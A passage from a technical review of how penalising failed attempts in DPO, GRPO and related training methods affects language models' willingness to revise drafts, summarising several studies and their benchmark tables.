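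A penalty on a likely option does the reverse. If the first step had penalised keeping the draft, the probabilities would have become 0.32 for keeping it, 0.43 for the small fix and 0.26 for the ambitious revision, so both kinds of revision would have become more likely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found this pattern in real training. They varied the penalty on selected tokens in failed attempts and tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the options. Heavier penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and heavier penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it.

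The effect therefore depends a good deal on which failures a method penalises. If it penalises only revisions that made the draft worse, it never penalises keeping the draft. If it also penalises answers that leave a wrong draft wrong, repeating a wrong draft counts as a failure, which encourages revision in a model that usually repeats its drafts. If the model may also decline to answer, declining can gain probability too.

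The effect also depends on whether the failures are sampled live or stored. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an ambitious revision before training can penalise it, so on average the update shrinks in proportion to $\pi_k$ as the revision becomes rarer. Training on a stored dataset repeats the same failure on every pass, however unlikely it has become. DPO's updates do shrink as the gap between the responses widens, but slowly if $\beta$ is small. However, live sampling can leave training with no ambitious revisions to reward. If their probability is 0.017, a group of eight revisions contains none about 87% of the time.

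### Penalties inside the text of a revision

A model writes a revision one token at a time, and a penalty on the finished text lowers the probability of each token given the text before it. If a model has written "The mistake is in step" and continues with "3" when the mistake was in step 2, the alternatives at that point are mostly other step numbers. Penalizing "3" therefore makes the model more likely to look for the mistake in another step. It makes keeping the draft more likely only indirectly, through parameters that also affect the earlier decision about whether to revise.

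GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gives every token of a failed attempt the same negative advantage, so the factor $1-\pi_k$ largely determines which tokens' scores change most. If a model opens with a revision, rather than a copy of the draft, 95% of the time, the penalty lowers that opening's score by only $0.05\eta$. The score of a wrong step number with a probability of 0.2 falls by $0.8\eta$, so the model learns to try a different fix. If the model opens with a revision only 20% of the time, the same failure lowers the opening's score by $0.8\eta$ and copying gains most of the probability, so the model learns to revise even less often.

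When a model makes a small edit, it usually copies the draft word for word up to that point, where the most likely alternative to the edit is often the draft's own next word. When it is, penalizing the edit shifts most of the probability it loses back to copying the draft. A revision that starts over with another method departs from the draft's wording early, and after that the alternatives are mostly other ways of carrying out the new method.

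### Training on penalties alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only with penalties need not soon lose the variety in its answers, as it should if penalties always moved probability onto the likeliest answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with eight attempts at each problem. They trained one version only on correct attempts, making those more likely, and another only on wrong attempts, making those less likely. They call the second method negative sample reinforcement.

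They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A high pass@1 means that a single answer is usually right, while a high pass@256 means that the model can still reach a correct answer within 256 tries, which requires some variety in its answers.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
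|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only on penalties captured nearly all of GRPO's pass@1 gain on MATH without any loss at pass@256, and the model's entropy stayed close to its starting level. Training only on rewards reduced variety, as expected from the softmax update with its signs reversed, because rewarding one option lowers the scores of all the others.

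The differences on the other two benchmarks are less reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gap between GRPO and penalties alone at pass@256 amounts to one problem. The MATH result comes from a much larger test set.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. With that mode on, the untrained model scored 94.5% at pass@1 on MATH. Training with penalties alone raised the non-thinking score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewards alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have let the model use an ability it already had. This fits the softmax update, which redistributes probability according to the probabilities the model already assigns and can't supply an answer the model has no tendency to produce.

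Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, is Zhu and colleagues' compromise. It penalises wrong attempts at full strength and multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched the best pass@1 of any method they tested but lost 0.2 points at pass@256.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got a much less favourable result for penalties alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, was the only one on which penalties alone kept pass@32 level with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both kinds of attempt. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on either kind of attempt alone damaged the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone produced no steady progress, and the model eventually generated garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until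 irrelevant ones became common. With rewards alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

A small reward for correct answers seems to prevent the worst of this. Tang and colleagues also ran Weighted-REINFORCE on all three models, and its average score over five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's each time. When they varied the balance between rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the best setting gave rewards half the weight of penalties. They write that heavier penalties made the model "overly cautious" and slowed its learning. The heavily penalised models wrote longer answers and had higher entropy, so they were slower to settle on an approach, which is almost the opposite of behaviour collapse. The measurements don't show that they were reluctant to attempt difficult problems.

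### How penalties can lengthen a search

Models often correct themselves within a single answer by checking a result and trying again, and penalizing wrong answers can encourage this. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a wrong answer finishes with an end-of-text token, so a penalty on the answer also makes that token less likely. The lost probability has to go to other continuations, and in their experiments it often went to ones that began with a word such as "Wait" and led to another check.

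Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that set all negative advantages to zero, which removed the penalties. In one test, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Without penalties, the number of attempts within each answer stopped growing, answers stopped getting longer, and accuracy was lower. Penalties also led the model to try more distinct equations during training. On hard math problems, training with penalties helped more when they doubled the answer length allowed at test time.

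The extra search helps only if the model can recognise a correct answer when it finds one. In Countdown, checking an equation is much easier than finding it. When multiplying long numbers, the model could do little to check its work, and penalties helped far less. After Setlur and colleagues trained the model on worked multiplications that included checks, reinforcement learning again produced longer answers and better results.

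In a toy model, a program guesses repeatedly among 100 actions, one of which is correct, and can also stop. If each guess fails independently with probability $p$, then $k$ guesses all fail with probability $p^k$, so the program can improve either by guessing better or by guessing more often. At the start, it is very likely to stop early. With penalties, the average number of steps rose from 15 to 45, and once the program was finding the correct action regularly, it learned to choose it directly. Without penalties, neither the number of steps nor the reward increased. This agrees with the softmax update, because stopping was the likely option and penalizing a likely option spreads probability to the others. Setlur and colleagues also prove that penalizing the most likely action when it is wrong raises entropy.

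Their full method adds a schedule of gradually harder problems and longer answers. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8% and its pass@32 from 65.2% to 67.2%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, pass@1 rose from 22.2% to 24.7% and pass@32 from 54.9% to 56.1%. These figures come from the whole method, so they don't measure the contribution of penalties. The comparison with and without negative advantages is better evidence for that.

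A tight limit on length reverses the effect. When Setlur and colleagues cut answers off at 4,000 tokens during training, promising searches that needed more tokens counted as failures. The model learned to finish early, and raising its test-time limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens brought no improvement. An ambitious revision is often longer than a small fix or a copy, so the same limit could penalise it for its length alone.

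These results concern correction before the model gives its answer. A penalty on a separate revision also lowers the probability of ending that revision, which might make the model check for longer. But the choice between copying the draft and changing it, which *e3* doesn't measure, comes near the beginning of the revision, where the penalty can favour copying.

### When both texts lose

A draft and its revision usually share most of their wording, so it is hard for training to lower the probability of one without affecting the other.

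Part of the difficulty is that the DPO loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. If training cuts these to 0.2 and 0.01, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616 with a $\beta$ of 0.1. But the model now gives the chosen response half as often, and the total probability of responses other than these two has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

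Cho and colleagues also observed this in a real model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over a small sample of preference pairs. Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and so did their total. Training for so many passes exaggerates the effect, but it also shows where the loss pushes the model if nothing stops it.

GRPO has a similar problem. The probability of a correct answer can fall or barely rise during training, which Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call lazy likelihood displacement in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had three small models make eight attempts at each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong attempts. For each problem, they made one GRPO update, measured how much the probability of the correct attempts had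 changed, and reset the model. They then repeated the test without penalizing the wrong attempts.

For many problems, correct attempts gained several times as much likelihood when failed attempts weren't penalized. With the penalties, correct attempts often became less likely in one of the models, DeepSeek-1.5B. The smallest gains came on problems where a wrong attempt was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. But removing the penalties entirely lowered average performance by 1.3% in full training of Qwen-Math-1.5B. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on tokens that most resembled the reasoning in correct attempts, which improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

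Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, give a compact account of why resemblance does the damage. They look at the output layer, the last set of parameters, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into scores for the next token. For two tokens with representations $x_1$ and $x_2$, the overlap between their updates is

$$(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\times(x_1\cdot x_2)$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the errors in the model's predictions of the two tokens, and each dot product measures how much two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If a correct and a wrong attempt use the same token in similar contexts, both dot products tend to be large and positive. In that case, an update that lowers the token's probability in the wrong attempt also lowers it in the correct one.

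Suppose a draft has 100 tokens and a revision changes only the fortieth. If DPO compares the two with the same input, the push up from one text and the push down from the other cancel exactly on the first 39 tokens, because these are identical and follow identical text. The pushes don't cancel on the fortieth token, where the texts differ. They nearly cancel on the remaining 60, which are the same in both texts but follow slightly different wording.

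When the reward and the penalty only nearly cancel, the penalty can be the larger of the two. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, finds that correct answers are harmed more when the wrong answers resemble them, and also when the model assigns the wrong answers a low probability, because unlikely tokens produce larger errors and so larger updates. A failed revision can easily meet both conditions, since it shares the draft's wording and the model may have assigned the change a low probability. The penalty could then make both the draft and the revision less likely and move the probability to some third text, which might be a better revision or a useless one. Because that text needn't be a copy of the draft, likelihood displacement doesn't always produce the same reluctance as in the three-option example.

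### Changing the weight of the negatives

Several methods keep the failed attempts but reduce their influence, including Bounded-DPO (Cho and colleagues) and ResRL (Lin and colleagues). *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's correct and incorrect solutions. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes LENS, which uses groups in which every attempt failed. The tests below measure how well models solve problems or follow instructions, and none involves revising a draft.

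| Method | What it weakens | Test | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-DPO | Further suppression of a rejected response that is already rare | Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement Distillation | Every rejected solution, by a fifth | Average of five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Equal weights, 47.7 | 48.3 |
| ResRL | Penalties on tokens that resemble those in correct attempts | Average of six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | Weighted-REINFORCE, 52.1 | 57.0 |
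| LENS | Penalties on mistakes the model was unsure of | MATH pass@1, Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, 54.1 | 56.6 |

Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original probabilities:

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Cho and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one half, so the mixture can't fall below half of its starting value, however rare the rejected response becomes. Any further improvement in the loss has to come from the chosen response. In the earlier example, where the two probabilities fell to 0.2 and 0.01, this loss rises slightly, from 0.693 to 0.698. They prove that for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability if every training step lowers the loss. The method also raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 27.5% to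 30.0%, although they ran each configuration only once.

Bounded-DPO protects the chosen response, which may not be the one that needs protecting. If the chosen response is an unrevised draft and the rejected one is an ambitious revision that failed, the loss is lowest when the model copies the draft every time. Bounded-DPO could therefore keep the draft's wording from becoming less likely and still leave the model unlikely to revise.

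Reinforcement Distillation makes a simpler adjustment by weakening the penalty on incorrect solutions. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct solutions, then on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect ones, with the penalty multiplied by 0.8. With equal weights and large training steps, the model reached about 81% on 500 MATH problems and then collapsed, as both kinds of solution rapidly became less likely. With a weight of 0.8 and the same step size, it learned just as fast and stayed stable. Smaller steps also prevented the collapse with equal weights, which is why the two weightings had similar final scores. Reducing the weight to 0.5 or 0.2 lowered the model's best performance.

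After this second stage, the model's pass@16 score rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 86.7% to 81.9% on AMC23. A uniform reduction makes each penalty smaller but doesn't change which alternatives gain probability. The incorrect solutions also came from the larger model, so the small one was learning to avoid mistakes it might never have made.

ResRL is more selective about which tokens it penalizes. For each problem, it finds the main directions along which the internal representations of tokens in correct attempts vary, then measures how much of each token's representation in a wrong attempt lies outside them. A token that lies mostly within these directions probably belongs to sound reasoning, so its penalty is reduced. Tokens that lie mostly outside get closer to the full penalty. Like Weighted-REINFORCE, ResRL multiplies rewards for correct attempts by 0.1. It beat Weighted-REINFORCE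 by an average of 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B, but by only 2.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 1.7-billion one. The 8-billion model did worse on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO also beat Weighted-REINFORCE for Qwen3-4B, by one point.

ResRL should reduce the harm from shared wording, but it might penalize ambitious revisions too much. If the successful revisions in a group are all small fixes, a failed attempt at a different method will resemble them least, so its tokens would keep the heaviest penalties, even where the reasoning was sound.

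LENS would probably penalise such an attempt less. It penalises each wrong answer according to the model's confidence in it, which Feng and colleagues measure as the average probability per token (a geometric mean, so that length alone doesn't make an answer look unlikely). When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with 16 attempts per problem, all-failed groups, which plain GRPO ignores, made up about 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. They give these groups a quarter of the normal weight because confidence is a weaker signal than correctness. Pass@16 on MATH rose from 72.7% to 75.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.7% to 84.4% for Qwen-2.5-3B, with the largest gains on hard problems.

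When every answer in a group is wrong, LENS subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so some wrong answers become more likely. Suppose two wrong answers have average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Before scaling, the formula gives them rewards of −1 and −0.5, which become −0.25 and +0.25 after subtracting the average. If the more confident answer copied a wrong draft and the other tried a new approach, training would move probability from copying towards the new approach, even though neither had worked.

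## How much does the rejected attempt add to what the model learns?

A preference pair also contains a good answer, and the model might learn mostly from it. If so, leaving out the failed attempts would hardly matter, and there would be little reason to worry that they make models reluctant to revise. One way to check is to train one copy of a model on the pairs and another on the chosen answers alone, as He et al. did with pairs from real attempts at self-correction.

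### Training with and without the rejected half

Each of the four models answered and then reviewed 26,981 multiple-choice questions about pictures. It then trained on pairs from its own harmful flips, where the rejected response is the revision, and its own recoveries, where the rejected response is the draft. The number of pairs ranged from 738 for LLaVA-V1.5-13B to 4,797 for the smaller LLaVA-V1.5 model.

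For comparison, He and colleagues trained each model to imitate the chosen responses without the rejected ones, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. These are the average gains over eight benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Pairs | Gain from the chosen answers alone | Further gain with DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.5-7B | 4,797 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-V1.5-13B | 738 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
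| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 2,361 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 1,853 | 1.26 | 0.62 |

The chosen answers alone produced at least half of the total gain in every model. The main exception is AI2D, a set of 3,088 questions about science diagrams. LLaVA-7B scored 52.71% on it before training, 52.73% after supervised training on the chosen answers and 54.81% after DPO, so nearly all of the gain came when DPO added the rejected attempts. For LLaVA-13B, the three scores were 55.95%, 56.00% and 58.92%. In the other two models, DPO added less than a point on AI2D.

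Across all models and benchmarks, DPO beat supervised training in 28 of 32 comparisons, but by more than a point in only four. Several of the benchmarks have just 500 questions, so a point is five questions. He and colleagues also give two sets of scores for the untrained LLaVA-7B, which differ by 1.84 points on MMBench (68.40% and 70.24%). That gap is larger than any difference between DPO and supervised training outside AI2D. DPO won often enough to be some evidence that the rejected attempt helps, though the eight results for each model aren't independent, because they all come from the same training.

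It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from failed revisions. The rejected responses include both failed revisions and wrong drafts, and the appendix gives examples of each but no separate results. He and colleagues also tested only the trained models' first answers and never asked them to revise. The experiment therefore supports a small benefit to drafting but doesn't show whether the models became more cautious.

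### When the chosen half has little to teach

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The DPO loss is then lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

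This extends the earlier formula for the odds of revising to any number of responses. Suppose a question has one right answer and two wrong ones, all equally likely under the reference model. The right answer makes up 90% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. The first wrong answer makes up 5% of the chosen responses and 80% of the rejected ones, and the second makes up 5% and 10%. With a $\beta$ of 1, the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 94%. That probability stays the same if the two wrong answers swap their shares of the rejected responses.

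The choice of failures does affect which wrong answer keeps more of the remaining 6%. Similarly, training on two different sets of failed revisions could produce models that are equally accurate but tend to make different kinds of revision, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

Pan and colleagues also consider a case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the model in training writes the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is small, they prove, the DPO update is approximately the same as supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. This happens because a model's probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing down random samples of its own responses has no effect on average:

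$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

In the experiments, DPO and supervised training gave similar results. The largest difference was on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 37.6% and supervised training scored 35.8%.

Failed revisions don't meet the conditions of this proof, because a developer selects them for having failed. The average over failures alone is

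$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ fails}\big]=\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{failure}\mid x)$$

which is generally not zero. Subtracting it makes failure less likely, so selected failures can teach something that random samples can't.

To compare the two halves directly, Pan and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, that had so far had only supervised training. They ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and varied one half of the pair at a time. These are the results on their larger dataset:

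| What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, from low quality to best | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 | 79.3, 78.6, 79.5, 80.4 |
| Rejected response, from high quality to worst | 33.6, 34.2, 34.5, 36.5 | 79.0, 80.2, 80.8, 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response raised the score by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one raised it by 2.9. On GSM8K, the scores varied by 1.8 points in both cases, with no steady trend. The chosen response therefore clearly matters more for general instructions, but not clearly for mathematics, which is closer to the tasks in most research on self-correction.

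In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model but reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Their chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model about as good as Tülu overall, and their rejected ones from the weaker 1.5B version. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2% to 63.4%. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised it to 63.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen pairs brought the model to 36.1%, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got by pairing their best responses with their worst.

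Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, improving them further added little. The difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more, up to a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale. They also have the clearest evidence that the rejected responses can matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs in which both responses came from weaker models. Imitating the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9% to 56.1%, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5%.

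Another test used Llama-3.1-8B's own responses as the chosen half of each pair and a smaller model's as the rejected half. DPO raised the average by 0.4 points, imitation lowered it by 1.2, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7. The gain is small, but the result is relevant to harmful flips because the chosen response there is also the model's own.

These findings are consistent if the rejected response matters more when the model can learn little from the chosen one. In Pan and colleagues' study, the model could learn by imitating the best responses. In a harmful flip, the chosen response is a draft that the model could already write, so more of what the model learns may come from the failed revision. The models in He and colleagues' study did improve by imitating their own answers, but those answers had been selected for correctness.

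### What a pair conveys besides correctness

DPO trains a model on every consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including ones the developer didn't intend. Geng and colleagues tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After it was trained to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, and it went far beyond the numbers in the data.

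The pairs built by He and colleagues contain an unintended difference of this kind. In their examples, revisions often begin with a phrase such as "Upon reviewing", while drafts do not. Pairs from harmful flips train the model to avoid the phrase, and pairs from recoveries train it to use it. On ScienceQA, one of their question sets, MiniCPM and InternLM made more harmful flips than recoveries, so the overall effect of training could be to discourage the phrase.

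Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters. They took solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems by a 4-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4B, and formed pairs in all four combinations of correct and wrong. They then trained the larger Nemotron-8B with DPO on each set. On science and other technical questions outside the training data, the results were nearly the same:

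| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Correct | 56.63% |

On mathematics, the untrained model scored about 71.1% and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones worked best, but even training it to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones improved on the untrained model.

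Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness labels contribute something, but that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. This is plausible for the pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are wrong. It is harder to apply to the pairs in which the wrong solution is labeled as preferred, since the rejected, correct solution probably has the better reasoning on average. Some of the gain may also come from keeping the best-performing version from each training run, which tends to raise scores whatever the labels are.

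In the table, scores are half a point higher when the rejected solution is wrong than when it is correct, while the correctness of the chosen solution changes them by about a tenth of a point. This would suggest that the rejected solution matters more, contrary to Pan and colleagues, but a half-point difference is too small to be conclusive.

Lee and colleagues have better evidence for the role of reasoning from a separate experiment with 16,500 pairs, in which a language model rated the solutions on five qualities. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps on any one quality worked about as well on hard mathematics as training on the full set. Selecting pairs by step coherence, or whether each step follows from the last, was the most reliable. But 87.1% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for overall strategy, so the experiment can hardly separate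 the effects of those two qualities.

If reasoning matters this much, labelling self-corrections by their final answers is crude. He et al. describe a model that first called a station platform crowded, then changed its answer to the correct "no" because it noticed a "Do not board" sign. Their rule would make this revision the chosen response, although the sign is weak evidence of how many people are on the platform.

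DPO and supervised training also use different losses, so a difference in results needn't come from the content of the rejected responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by using gibberish of the same length as the rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, always with correct programs by GPT-4o as the chosen responses. With gibberish as the rejected responses, the three larger models did about as well as with supervised training on the chosen programs alone, so the DPO loss by itself added little.

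Real failed programs did up to 1.28 percentage points better than gibberish, even when Cai and colleagues attached them to the wrong problems. Failed programs with their tokens shuffled still did up to 0.73 points better than gibberish. These effects are small, but they appeared at every model size. A model can't learn about a particular mistake from a shuffled program for a different problem, so part of the benefit of a failed attempt apparently doesn't depend on how it failed.

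### Are near misses better negatives?

Many researchers expect a nearly correct answer to teach more than an obviously bad one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. The first copy scored 66% on its own, and the two copies together scored 81%.

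The combination did best when the wrong answers in training were other options from the same question. It still reached 70% with wrong answers from an unrelated test, where a question about chemical compounds might be paired with "is playing the piano". This method ranks given options and can't easily write its own answers. It might also benefit from learning how test writers phrase wrong options, which would favour near misses in particular.

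There is also a theoretical argument for near misses, which *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes for DPO. DPO's updates shrink as the model learns to separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The paper infers that pairs with a smaller quality gap keep providing useful updates because they are harder to separate. But this applies only later in training, because at the start training has not yet separated any pair, whatever its quality gap.

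Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach wrong answers. They then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. The rejected responses were either these plausible failures or the model's ordinary ones. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

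| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary failures rejected | Plausible failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

(The averages in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

The gains from plausible failures are between 0.3 and 0.6 points, too small to be strong evidence. Ordinary failures also do little harm to two of the models. They harm Qwen2.5-3B more, but over a third of that loss came from GPQA, where the score fell from 32.3% to 21.2%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and the model may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the reasoning.

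*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) reports larger differences for a method that trains on both demonstrations and a model's own attempts. Compared with using no negatives, adding nearly correct solutions as negative examples raised average accuracy by 2.02 points and pass@32 by 3.92 points, while adding clearly invalid solutions lowered them by 0.52 and 4.03 points.

Cai and colleagues found the reverse. In their experiments, every model learned more from the failures of smaller models than from its own. When they gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, the larger model's accuracy on code rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. They suggest that a model's own failures are near misses that share too much with the correct answer. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and a program returns it correctly except when every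 number is negative, when it returns zero. Rejecting that program also penalises much that is correct, which is less of a problem with a program that gets the central idea wrong and returns the smallest number.

One experiment tested this by having a model write eight wrong programs for each problem and selecting those with either high or low probability under the reference model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, unlikely failures led to 63.1% accuracy and likely ones to 61.9%. This difference is smaller than the one between source models, but the comparison is cleaner because the two sets of programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths.

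Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a near miss. Hamdan and Yuret count a wrong answer on the right topic, Di and colleagues count one that scores well with a judge, and Cai and colleagues count one that the model was already likely to give. A small model's wrong program can be on topic but still be one that the model being trained was unlikely to write. Di and colleagues' plausible failures also came from a separate model, so their advantage over ordinary failures may be partly due to their source.

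Di and colleagues say that a model's own failures make poor rejected responses because they are too obviously wrong. Cai and colleagues agree that they make poor rejected responses, but say this is because they are too close to being right.

### Which kind of negative is a failed revision?

A failed revision is the model's own error, but it can be plausible or implausible. In He and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-13B correctly answers that a howler monkey is black, then changes its answer to dark brown. LLaVA-7B correctly identifies the Tower of Pisa, then changes its answer to a clock tower in Mecca. Hamdan and Yuret would count both wrong answers as near misses because each is an option from the same question as the correct answer, but only "dark brown" is at all plausible.

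The probability that a model assigns to a failed revision depends on the prompt. He and colleagues' prompts contain only the question and the picture, so a first answer that apologises for a previous response is very unlikely. The same apology is much more likely when the prompt includes the draft. The unlikely version might teach the model more, based on Cai and colleagues' results, but it is unlikely here partly because of its opening words. The model could lower the loss by learning to avoid those words without learning anything about towers.

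An ambitious revision that fails usually differs from its draft in more places than a small slip does. If Cai and colleagues are right, this stronger contrast could make it a more useful negative example, but it would be less useful if models learn more from near misses, because the model has to sort through more differences. Both predictions are about how well the model solves problems, though, and its willingness to revise could change without much effect on its problem-solving.

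The experiment with headings may be the best guide to what happens to a model's willingness to revise. If the chosen response is always an unchanged draft and the rejected one is always an ambitious revision, the two consistently differ in the amount of change, as the responses in that experiment did in the number of headings. DPO could then push the model towards changing less and less. Pairing a failed ambitious revision with a successful one of similar size would remove that difference, much as the model's number of headings stayed almost the same when both responses in a pair had three.

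## Do models trained on their own corrections stop making substantial changes?

Models trained on their own corrections often stop making substantial changes. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues trained models to correct themselves and found that many returned their first answer with few or no changes. This happened both with and without negative examples, so failed revisions can't fully explain it and may explain only a small part.

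### Imitating successful corrections

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems from MATH, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The instruction was the same whether the solution was right or wrong, so the model had to determine which it was.

From these exchanges they built datasets for two kinds of supervised training. For STaR, they kept the cases where the model had turned a wrong draft into a correct revision. For a method they call Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem and presented each correct answer as a revision of the wrong one. They also made an extended version of each dataset with examples in which both answers were correct, which should teach the model to leave correct drafts alone. These are the results on 500 test problems, as shares of all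 problems:

| Training | Draft correct | Revision correct | Recoveries | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

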